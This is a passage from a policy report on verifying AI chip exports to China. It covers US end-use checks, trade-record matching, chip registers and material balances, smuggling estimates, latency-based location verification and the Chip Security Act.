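BIS amended its regulations to match. A company could now go on the Entity List because its government had persistently prevented a check, even if the company had done nothing wrong. This is hard on the company, but it gives the company a reason to press its government to allow a visit. The policy also gives governments less reason to refuse. Before October 2022, a government could block a visit to protect a guilty company from an unfavourable finding, with little consequence. After the change, the company risked the heavier penalty of being put on the Entity List even if the visit was blocked.

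BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that day, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, and removed nine that it had verified. In December 2022 it removed another 25 Chinese organisations after checks that MOFCOM had helped arrange. It moved Yangtze Memory to the Entity List, citing a risk that the company would supply companies already on that list. It also added nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow had not allowed checks. In August 2023, shortly before Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, travelled to Beijing, BIS removed another 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List.

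The deadlines seem to have led to visits that years of requests had not, although the timing of the 2023 removals suggests that diplomacy helped. A removal shows only that officials were satisfied about a company at the time, not what the company did with its purchases the following year.

The deadlines also do not make visits a surprise, because a government can give the company several weeks' notice and still meet a 60-day deadline. In 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China, quoted a letter about chipmaking equipment from members of both parties. They complained that visits needed advance permission from the Chinese authorities, could take "weeks or months to arrange" and were escorted by security personnel.

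### China's checks on foreign buyers

China has given itself similar powers over foreign customers. Under its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, exporters of controlled goods must submit documents about the end user and end use, issued by the end user or its government. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the goods to anyone else without permission. The law requires the Chinese authorities to assess and verify end users, and allows them to restrict or ban sales to those that break their promises.

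China's regulations on dual-use goods, which took effect in December 2024, added a watch list that closely resembles the American Unverified List. MOFCOM can list a foreign importer or end user that fails to cooperate with verification in time and so leaves the ministry unable to confirm who is using the goods and for what. Chinese exporters cannot use simplified licences to supply a listed company. They must submit a risk assessment with each licence application, and the ministry's usual time limit for deciding does not apply. A company can ask to come off the list once it has cooperated.

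Each government thus claims the right to verify customers in the other's territory, but neither can send officials to inspect sites there without consent. China has leverage because foreign manufacturers need its minerals and other materials. If the United States wants better access to data centres in China, it may have to let Chinese officials visit American companies that buy those materials. This would be a modest form of reciprocal inspection, in which each side checked only the goods it had sold.

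### Staff and follow-up

Even with full Chinese cooperation, BIS could visit only a small share of US exporters' customers. In 2004 it had five attachés abroad, and it completed about 600 end-use visits in nearly 100 countries that fiscal year. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). In testimony to Congress, BIS head Kessler said the agency had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad and asked for money to raise the number to 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The 2026 figure may include staff other than export control officers, so the number of people who make visits has not necessarily doubled.

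Domestic enforcement staff are also stretched. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) reports an average of 26 cases and 19 further leads per enforcement agent. Congress has since provided at least $10 million specifically to enforce the rules on who may use advanced AI chips and for what purposes (Mondaq, 2026).

More visits would achieve little if BIS did not act on the results, and the audit of the Russia and Belarus checks found many lapses. Of the 157 files auditors examined, 111 lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in the main case system. For seven checks, specialists could not find any supporting documents, including the report of the visit. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had produced no investigative lead. Fifteen of the 94 unverified checks had not resulted in an entry on the internal watch list, and one entry was made 706 days late. BIS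 blamed some of the delays on the workload that followed the sanctions on Russia.

A second audit found similar problems in China and Hong Kong, where they matter most for AI chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that BIS was not effectively monitoring post-shipment verifications there. Managers had not made sure that open verifications had taken place. China's restrictions cannot explain this, because BIS does not need China's permission to track its own requests.

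Outsiders should become better able to follow the programme. A 2025 law requires BIS to report to congressional committees on its end-use checks every year, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

### How much a sample of visits can find

BIS cannot visit every buyer, so it matters how likely a limited number of visits is to uncover cheating. Suppose the United States licenses 1,000 consignments of chips and the buyers divert 20 of them, or 2 per cent. An official who picks one consignment at random has a 98 per cent chance of picking one that is in order. If officials make *n* random visits, and a visit always exposes a diversion, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

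P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

Fifty visits would give officials about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 140 visits. Ten visits, or 1 per cent of the 1,000 consignments, would give them about an 18 per cent chance. The inspector general's office estimated that BIS checks less than 1 per cent of exported items a year.

The formula gives a best case, because it assumes that a visit never misses a diversion. That is unlikely when the buyer has notice of the visit and time to prepare. If visits expose only half of the diversions they check, the chance that any one visit finds a diversion falls from 2 to 1 per cent, and the chance that 50 visits find at least one falls from 64 to about 40 per cent.

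A host government can also reduce the chance of detection by refusing visits. Suppose it blocks access to 10 of the 20 diverted consignments and to no others. Fifty random visits among the remaining 990 would again have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one diversion, even if each visit were fully effective. If the visits also missed half of the diversions, the chance would be about 22 per cent. If the government blocked access to all 20, no visit would find one. A refusal is a warning sign, and the 2022 deadlines treat it as one. But governments also refuse visits to protect commercial secrets or on grounds of sovereignty, so some refusals will be false alarms.

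BIS targets its visits rather than choosing them at random. If intelligence can identify a group of buyers who divert 10 per cent of their consignments, ten visits within that group have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one diversion, compared with 18 per cent across all buyers. The gain depends on how well officials choose which buyers to visit. The auditors found that specialists used different methods and that most did not say whether they followed the agency's own targeting guide. One specialist looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years, by which time an AI chip may have done most of its useful work.

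Targeting also makes the results hard to generalise. Unfavourable ratings made up 5.6 per cent of the Russia and Belarus checks, but that figure is not an estimate of the share of American exports that buyers diverted. It is pushed up because specialists picked transactions that looked risky, and pushed down by missed diversions and unfinished checks. To estimate how much cheating occurs overall, a state would also need to make some random visits, and the host would have to accept inspections of companies that nobody suspected.

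### The January 2026 rule for the H200

In January 2026, BIS made it possible to sell the H200 to China, but it will consider an application case by case only if the exporter meets certain conditions. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits.

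An independent laboratory in the United States has to test every shipment before it leaves, choosing a representative sample and confirming the chips' TPP, memory and connection speeds. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. The policy applies only to exports from the United States. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), BIS still presumes that it will refuse re-exports to China and transfers within China. H200s made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, where officials can examine them without asking anyone's permission.

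A volume cap limits the total TPP of a chip model sent to China and Macau to half the total that customers in the United States have received for domestic use since the model went on sale. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, exporters could send up to 300,000, and the allowance would grow with further American sales. BIS can check compliance from sales records. However, the cap limits only one source of China's compute.

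The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use and describe the customer's physical security. It must also explain how the customer screens people who want to use the chips remotely, and list intended remote users with links to China, Russia or six other places. Unless BIS agrees, a customer that rents out the chips may not give the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained on them to users whom the exporter has not disclosed.

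| Condition | Main evidence | What a visit in China could add |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed and memory | Laboratory test in the United States | Very little |
| Volume cap | Exporters' sales records | Nothing |
| Physical security | The customer's description | Officials can see guards, locks and entry records |
| No military use | Declarations and company records | Officials can see who occupies the site, but not what the chips are calculating |
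| No forbidden remote users | User list and screening procedures | Account records, if the customer shows them |
| No unauthorised transfer of model weights | The customer's undertaking | Very little, because copying a file leaves the original in place |

The conditions that BIS can verify well are thus mostly about the product and the American market. Its main security worry is use by the Chinese military, and the conditions that address this rest largely on what Chinese customers say about themselves. BIS states that it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate. It has no power to make a Chinese data centre open its account records, but it can refuse the customer's next application.

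The rule had little early use. In April 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told senators that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The House Select Committee cites press reports that Beijing had approved purchases by three Chinese technology companies and that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading AI firms. Sales on that scale would give the few American officials who visit Chinese sites much more to check.

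### Checks that need fewer officials

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) proposes ways for BIS to do more with its existing resources. The report, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, selects methods that could be in use within about a year. Exporters or private auditors accredited by BIS would do some of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet.

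On-site inspections are an effective but expensive way to establish where chips are, so the report recommends saving them for high-risk exports. An auditor could instead direct a video tour of the data centre, which is cheaper but easier to stage. Chips could also transmit their approximate location, and an odd result could prompt a video tour or a visit. To establish who the buyer is, exporters could use software that searches company filings for hidden owners. This helps before a sale but cannot monitor the customer afterwards. To check end use, exporters could compare the buyer's declaration with public records of its business. For example, a small property company that orders several hundred AI servers would need to explain why it wants them.

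The sampling arithmetic is a reason to combine the methods. Cheap checks on every consignment would help officials find the suspicious ones, so each expensive visit would be more likely to expose a diversion. Officials would still need Chinese consent. MOFCOM's 2007 announcement concerned foreign governments, and it is unclear whether the ministry would treat a private auditor who reports to BIS any differently.

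Avellar also suggests that experience with these checks could help states monitor future international agreements on AI. States would get useful practice in counting chips and judging ambiguous evidence, but an exporter has leverage that a party to a reciprocal limit would lack. If China refuses a visit to a data centre full of H200s, BIS can stop the next shipment. It has no comparable way to press for access to a data centre full of Huawei chips.

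## Matching trade records and counting chips

When a German factory sells 50 tonnes of a chemical to a buyer in Brazil, Germany can record the export and Brazil can record the import. Anyone with both records can compare them without visiting either country. If Germany leaves the sale out of its figures, Brazil's figures will still include it. The method therefore requires no trust in either government, as long as the two do not collude.

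### Two declarations of one sale

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies this method to chemicals that a state could use in weapons. It sorts them into three schedules, with warfare agents such as sarin in Schedule 1 and chemicals that industry uses in bulk in Schedule 3. Each of the convention's 193 members tells the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) how much of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it exported to and imported from each other country in the previous year. The OPCW's secretariat compares the exporter's total with the importer's and writes to both governments if they differ by more than a set limit. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), that limit is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals.

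The two totals usually disagree. In the declarations for 2023, OPCW (2025) counted 807 transfers above the reporting thresholds and found discrepancies in 567 of them, or 70 per cent. They involved 89 states.

Discrepancies are common under the convention, and the guidance lists many innocent causes. Officials mistype a number or enter kilograms as tonnes. Some countries use a comma as the decimal mark, so "1,500 tonnes" there means one and a half tonnes. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January produces a discrepancy in both years. One government may report the whole weight of a mixture and another only the weight of the listed chemical in it. Exporters sometimes name a country that the cargo merely passed through, and governments do not always know what has moved through their free ports.

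In one of the guidance's examples, state A declares exports of 55 tonnes to state B, which declares imports of 20. State A checks its files and finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The gap shrinks from 35 tonnes to 15, which is below the limit, so the secretariat no longer treats it as a discrepancy, even though nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes.

The OPCW's inspections give some support to the innocent explanation. Its inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 2024 and recorded no uncertainties, but after 108 of the visits they recommended that the state supply more information in its declarations. However, they were checking plants, not tracing the mismatched shipments.

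Declarations of Schedule 1 chemicals agree much better. Members declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sender and the recipient reported 28 of them. These transfers are rare, and states report each one separately. An annual total for a bulk chemical combines the sales of many companies and can hide one company's mistake. AI chips are far more numerous than Schedule 1 shipments, but each chip has a serial number, so states could match their records one transfer at a time.

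Nuclear safeguards use a lighter version of the method. States that accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that widened inspectors' access, report their exports of specialised nuclear equipment every quarter. They give the quantity, the date and where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state confirms a shipment only if the IAEA asks. This saves work and produces fewer spurious mismatches, but if an exporter leaves out a shipment, the IAEA may not know to ask. Two rivals who suspected each other of hiding chips would probably want the chemical rule, under which both sides always declare.

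Outsiders have already tried the comparison on AI servers, using published customs statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by an AI research group, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled. Some of the gap may have innocent causes; for example, import statistics usually credit goods to the country that made them, even if they arrived from another.

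The comparison was possible partly because Chinese customs officers had little reason to hide the imports. Selling the restricted chips inside China does not break Chinese law. If China had promised to limit its compute, it would have a motive to keep the servers out of its statistics, and the gap might disappear.

Matching also depends on honest descriptions. On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, in the free trade zone of the country's main airport. The paperwork described them as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If they had got through, they would not have appeared in Malaysia's server statistics, or in China's if the importer had repeated the description.

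### A register from factory to data centre

A register of individual chips would avoid many of the problems with annual totals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run across many sites, so a search for a few giant buildings could miss a violation. Chips come from a small number of factories, so verifiers could start tracking them there.

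The register would open an entry when a packaging plant joins a processor to its memory, tests the result and gives the working chip a serial number. Each later holder would add to the entry, creating a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held the chip. A seller would record each sale, but the chip would count as the seller's until the buyer confirmed receipt. Operators would also have to report chips that broke down, were returned for repair or were scrapped, because these would otherwise look like smuggled chips.

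On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a system containing 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre. It had found the chips' serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, said it had traced the numbers to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*). Gigabyte did not know how the system had got to Shanghai. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte had obtained the required export permits and a signed agreement against resale to restricted destinations.

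Gigabyte's records identified the last declared holder quickly, but only after journalists had found the system, about a year after it shipped. If a register had required holders to confirm their stock every quarter, the Malaysian customer would have had to report the system missing within months or lie. An auditor could check for false reports by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips. Because people can falsify labels, the auditor would also need to read the identifier stored in the chip's hardware.

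Many companies under several governments would have to report:

| Stage | Who would report | What they would declare |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, SMIC in China | Silicon wafers processed and working processors obtained |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States, Chinese memory makers | High-bandwidth memory sold, and to whom |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC and specialist packaging firms | Finished chips and their serial numbers |
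| First sale | Nvidia, Huawei and other chip designers | The first buyer of each chip |
| Server assembly | Companies such as Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro | Which chips are in which server |
| Resale and shipping | Distributors and customs services | Every change of owner or country |
| Use | Data-centre operators | Chips received, installed, broken and removed |

The governments of transit countries would find it hard to declare the chips on their territory. On 30 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them so that Malaysian authorities could monitor end use. A government that needs the seller to tell it who has the chips cannot declare them itself.

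Everyone would also have to count the same thing. A Blackwell chip contains two processors in one package, so a company that counted processors would report twice as many as one that counted packages. A written definition of the unit would prevent this discrepancy.

Companies would dislike giving foreign officials a list of their customers. An independent secretariat could hold the entries and tell governments only about mismatches that concern them. The OPCW takes a smaller precaution of this kind in its guidance, where it asks governments to refer to a discrepancy by a code in emails instead of naming the other state.

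### What the accounts leave unexplained

Nuclear inspectors use a simple sum, the material balance, to compare a plant's records with what is physically there:

opening stock + additions − recorded removals − counted stock = unaccounted

Suppose a country starts the year with 200,000 registered chips. It makes or imports another 1,000,000, and records that 150,000 have been scrapped or re-exported. At the end of the year, inspectors estimate that it has 1,020,000. Then

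200,000 + 1,000,000 − 150,000 − 1,020,000 = 30,000 chips.

Whether 30,000 missing chips is alarming depends on how accurate the figures are. The accounts of a plutonium processing plant never balance perfectly, because some material sticks in the pipes and instruments cannot measure the rest exactly. Chips are whole objects and could in principle be counted exactly, but inspectors would probably count those at a sample of sites and estimate the total, and some companies would file late or forget to report chips they had scrapped. Suppose these errors give the balance a standard error, or typical error, of 12,000 chips, which is 1 per cent of the 1.2 million that passed through the account.

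The two states then have to choose how often they are willing to accuse an honest country. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the alarm should sound at

1.645 × 12,000 ≈ 19,700 chips.

The gap of 30,000 is well above this. An honest country would show a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time, so the other side would have good reason to demand an explanation.

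Smaller diversions are much harder to catch. If a country diverts 12,000 chips, the average gap will be 12,000, and the alarm will sound only if errors add at least another 7,700, which has about a 26 per cent chance of happening. The chance of detection reaches 50 per cent for a diversion of 19,700 chips and 95 per cent for about 39,500. Yet 12,000 chips are enough to matter. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that High-Flyer, the trading firm behind the AI company DeepSeek, had acquired more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022, when few other Chinese companies had as many.

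Halving the standard error to 6,000 chips would mean the alarm could be set at about 9,900, and inspectors would catch a diversion of 12,000 about 64 per cent of the time. If the error came entirely from sampling, this would take roughly four times as large a sample. With the original error, lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise the threshold to about 27,900 chips and cut the chance of catching a diversion of 12,000 to 9 per cent.

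Inspectors also have a better chance of detecting a steady diversion if they add up several years of records. A country that diverted 12,000 chips a year would be missing 48,000 after four years. If each year's errors were independent, the standard error of the four-year total would only double, to 24,000, and the chance of detection would again be about 64 per cent. But by then the first diverted chips would have been in use for years. Repeated tests would also increase an honest country's risk of a false alarm. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each annual balance, it would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

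Errors may also be systematic. If data centres routinely fail to report scrapped chips, the gap between recorded and counted chips will grow every year without any cheating, and taking more samples will not remove it. Serial numbers would help because inspectors could ask companies about specific chips instead of arguing over a national total.

### How many chips smugglers have diverted

Nobody keeps an account of the world's AI chips, so estimates of diversion rely on indictments, journalism and advertisements. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400. These numbers implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate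 their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the flow of smuggled chips into China from both ends. At the export end, public allegations of diverted or missing chips totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI discounted this total because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each might sell in a year and added an allowance for buyers who import directly, which gave a median of about 700,000. Its combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's total compute.

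| Source | Period | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges overlap, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled its resale figures partly on CNAS's method. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because it believes smugglers were moving newer, faster chips. In number of chips, its median is 466,000 and ChinaTalk's is 378,000.

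The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect around a quarter of it, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but no one knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch. Two cases supply nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total in the public evidence. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China. The second concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI used a crude material balance for this case, subtracting the equivalent of 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites from the at least 136,000 that Megaspeed imported, which leaves a difference of 50,000.

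C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, took a narrower approach, examining six months of government records and counting only chips that the documents or trade data expressly mentioned. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips, so its count is useful as evidence that diversion happens but a poor guide to the total.

All these figures are much larger than the diversions that the balance above would fail to detect. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, according to Epoch AI. If inspectors could account for those 7 million chips with a standard error of 1 per cent, the alarm would sound when about 115,000 were missing. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 diverted chips is about four times that. Without a register,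 outsiders have to work out even Nvidia's sales of each model from its revenue and estimated prices.

### Chips that never crossed a border

Export records leave out the chips that China makes for itself, and a material balance can miss them too. Suppose Chinese factories produce 1,000,000 chips, declare 900,000, and send the other 100,000 to a site that inspectors do not visit. The recorded additions and the counted stock are then both 100,000 too low, so the balance shows no missing chips.

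Five Chinese companies supplied 47 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Of the 2.008 million shipped, Huawei supplied 572,000, or 28 per cent. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Nvidia shipped 678,000, or 34 per cent of the total, which was 44 per cent fewer than it shipped a year earlier.

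Sources disagree even about which of the two leaders is ahead. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although the company concedes that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* also puts Huawei ahead, but it compares the new computing power each company supplies, using the chips' rated speed, which may not match real performance. IDC counts units, so a slow chip counts as much as a fast one. Nvidia's share in the first half is also hard to reconcile with TrendForce's projection of a nearly 80 per cent share for Chinese suppliers. Outsiders who cannot agree on which company sells more are unlikely to notice 12,000 missing chips.

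China's output is still small by world standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. It also estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. A verifier interested only in the global balance might therefore tolerate some error about Chinese production today. But a reciprocal agreement would set a limit for China itself, and the same error would be large relative to that limit.

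ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an IFP forecast that the compute available to China, including smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. American-designed chips would supply about 65 per cent of the 2027 total. Even a perfect record of those chips would miss the other 35 per cent, or about 3.1 million H100-equivalents.

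### Access to Chinese and Taiwanese factories

To count Chinese chips, verifiers would need access to the plants that make them. The simplest place to start would be packaging and testing, where finished chips first get serial numbers. Inspectors might be able to stay at the exit and count sealed trays without seeing how the plant works. Similarly, under their 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. Chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles, so chip inspectors would also need production records to compare with their tray counts.

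Chip foundry records would provide one check. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors of the H100's size, but some fail testing. The share that work, called the yield, varies between factories and over time. An error of ten percentage points in the declared yield would throw off the count by about 6 chips per wafer, or 60,000 over 10,000 wafers. Verifiers would therefore need test results as well as the number of wafers. Foundries guard their yields closely because competitors could use them to judge how good a foundry's technology is and what its chips cost.

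Verifiers could also compare a company's declared chip output with its memory purchases. An H200 carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a company that bought 600,000 stacks could have made 100,000 such chips. If it declared 80,000, it would have to show the 120,000 unused stacks. Epoch AI regards a shortage of this memory as the main obstacle to greater Chinese chip output, so the stacks are worth counting. As Chinese companies learn to make their own memory, verifiers would need access to the plants that produce it too.

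China would have its own reason to refuse, because the United States could use a list of China's memory suppliers, packaging plants and yields to see where new export controls would do the most damage. China might agree only if the United States promised not to use the data that way, and it would have trouble checking such a promise.

A reciprocal count would have to cover Taiwan as well, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there. China would want to know how many go to American data centres, and American declarations alone would not satisfy it. Taiwan would be very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors to its most valuable factories. China also regards Taiwan as its own territory and would object if the Taiwanese government signed an agreement as a state. An independent body might get round this by dealing with TSMC and the island's authorities without recognising them as a government. The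 IAEA already inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan while treating its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental.

Even if every factory were open to inspection, the accounts would need a starting figure for the chips China already has. The 90 per cent range for smuggled compute alone spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents. China could narrow it by declaring the smuggled chips, but the declaration would identify companies that had bought them, and BIS could put those companies on the Entity List. The United States would probably have to promise those buyers an amnesty before China declared the chips.

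## Chips that report their location

A register records where a chip should be, but somebody has to visit the data centre to confirm that it is there. With location verification, the chip supplies some of the evidence over the internet while it is running. The US Congress is close to requiring some form of monitoring for exported AI chips. China has already questioned Nvidia about whether its chips secretly report their location.

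### What a fast reply proves

As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, GPS is a poor way to locate chips because its signals can be faked and often cannot get through data centre walls. The leading alternative is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message.

A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, a random number the server has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the digital signature. The server checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer recorded when it made the chip. Nobody can reuse an old reply because the number is new, and a different computer nearby cannot answer in the chip's place because it lacks the secret key.

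Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in China, because even the island of Hainan is more than 1,800 km away. A 25-millisecond reply would be inconclusive. A circle with a radius of 2,500 km includes Hainan and part of the Chinese mainland, but the chip might still be in Malaysia, because indirect cable routes and equipment along the way add delay. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. Signals travel about 50% faster through air than through fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow 1,500 km for the 10-millisecond reply.

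The reply shows only that something holding the key was inside the circle at that moment, not who was using the chip.

The check therefore depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracts it, another device in a permitted country can sign the replies while the chip is somewhere else, and the timing will measure the distance to that device. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue and expect chips to need better protection against tampering. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that critics fear a state could mislead the servers with proxies or artificial delays. This is a serious problem for a system that tries to calculate an exact position, but it matters less for one that calculates only a maximum distance, because extra delay enlarges the area where the chip could be and makes it harder to show that the chip is in a permitted country.

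A missing reply is harder to interpret, because chips can go silent for innocent reasons. CSIS notes that some data centres have no outside internet connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Suppose a system monitors 100,000 chips and 1,000 are silent for such reasons. If smugglers then take 500 others, only a third of the silent chips will be smuggled. Investigators would do better to look for clusters, such as one customer whose 500 chips all went silent in the same week.

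The method also cannot locate chips before they are installed, because a chip must be switched on to respond to a landmark server. Avellar lists shipping and warehousing as its blind spots. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

### Nvidia's software

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, but the method's accuracy is less certain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports a tracking law, says it can place a chip within about 50 miles, while Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, says tens to hundreds of miles. Both figures are advocates' estimates rather than errors measured in a trial. Either would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China,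 but even 50 miles is too coarse to distinguish Hong Kong from neighboring Shenzhen.

With Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, customers install open-source software on their servers, and it sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works with the Hopper, Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, but that only Blackwell and Vera Rubin get a cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine. This excludes the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, citing Reuters, reports that the software can estimate location from response times, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation.

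Ordinary geolocation by internet address is weak evidence of where a chip is. *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia processors, including 32 of the advanced B300 model, at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava warned that this was not definitive, because traffic can pass through China on its way to hardware elsewhere. If a chip sent a signed reply to a landmark server in China within a few milliseconds, that would be much stronger evidence.

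On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the monitoring tool Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool was monitoring more than 100,000 chips at the time. That was less than 2 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement and did not explain how it would verify locations during US audits.

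The announcement undercuts an objection from Nvidia's trade association, which in March 2026 called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Tracking smugglers is harder than tracking cooperative customers, and the association could still be right that nobody has tested tracking on smugglers.

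### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the final approval needed to include the Act in the annual defence bill on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of 5 December it had not passed this one, so the Act was not yet law.

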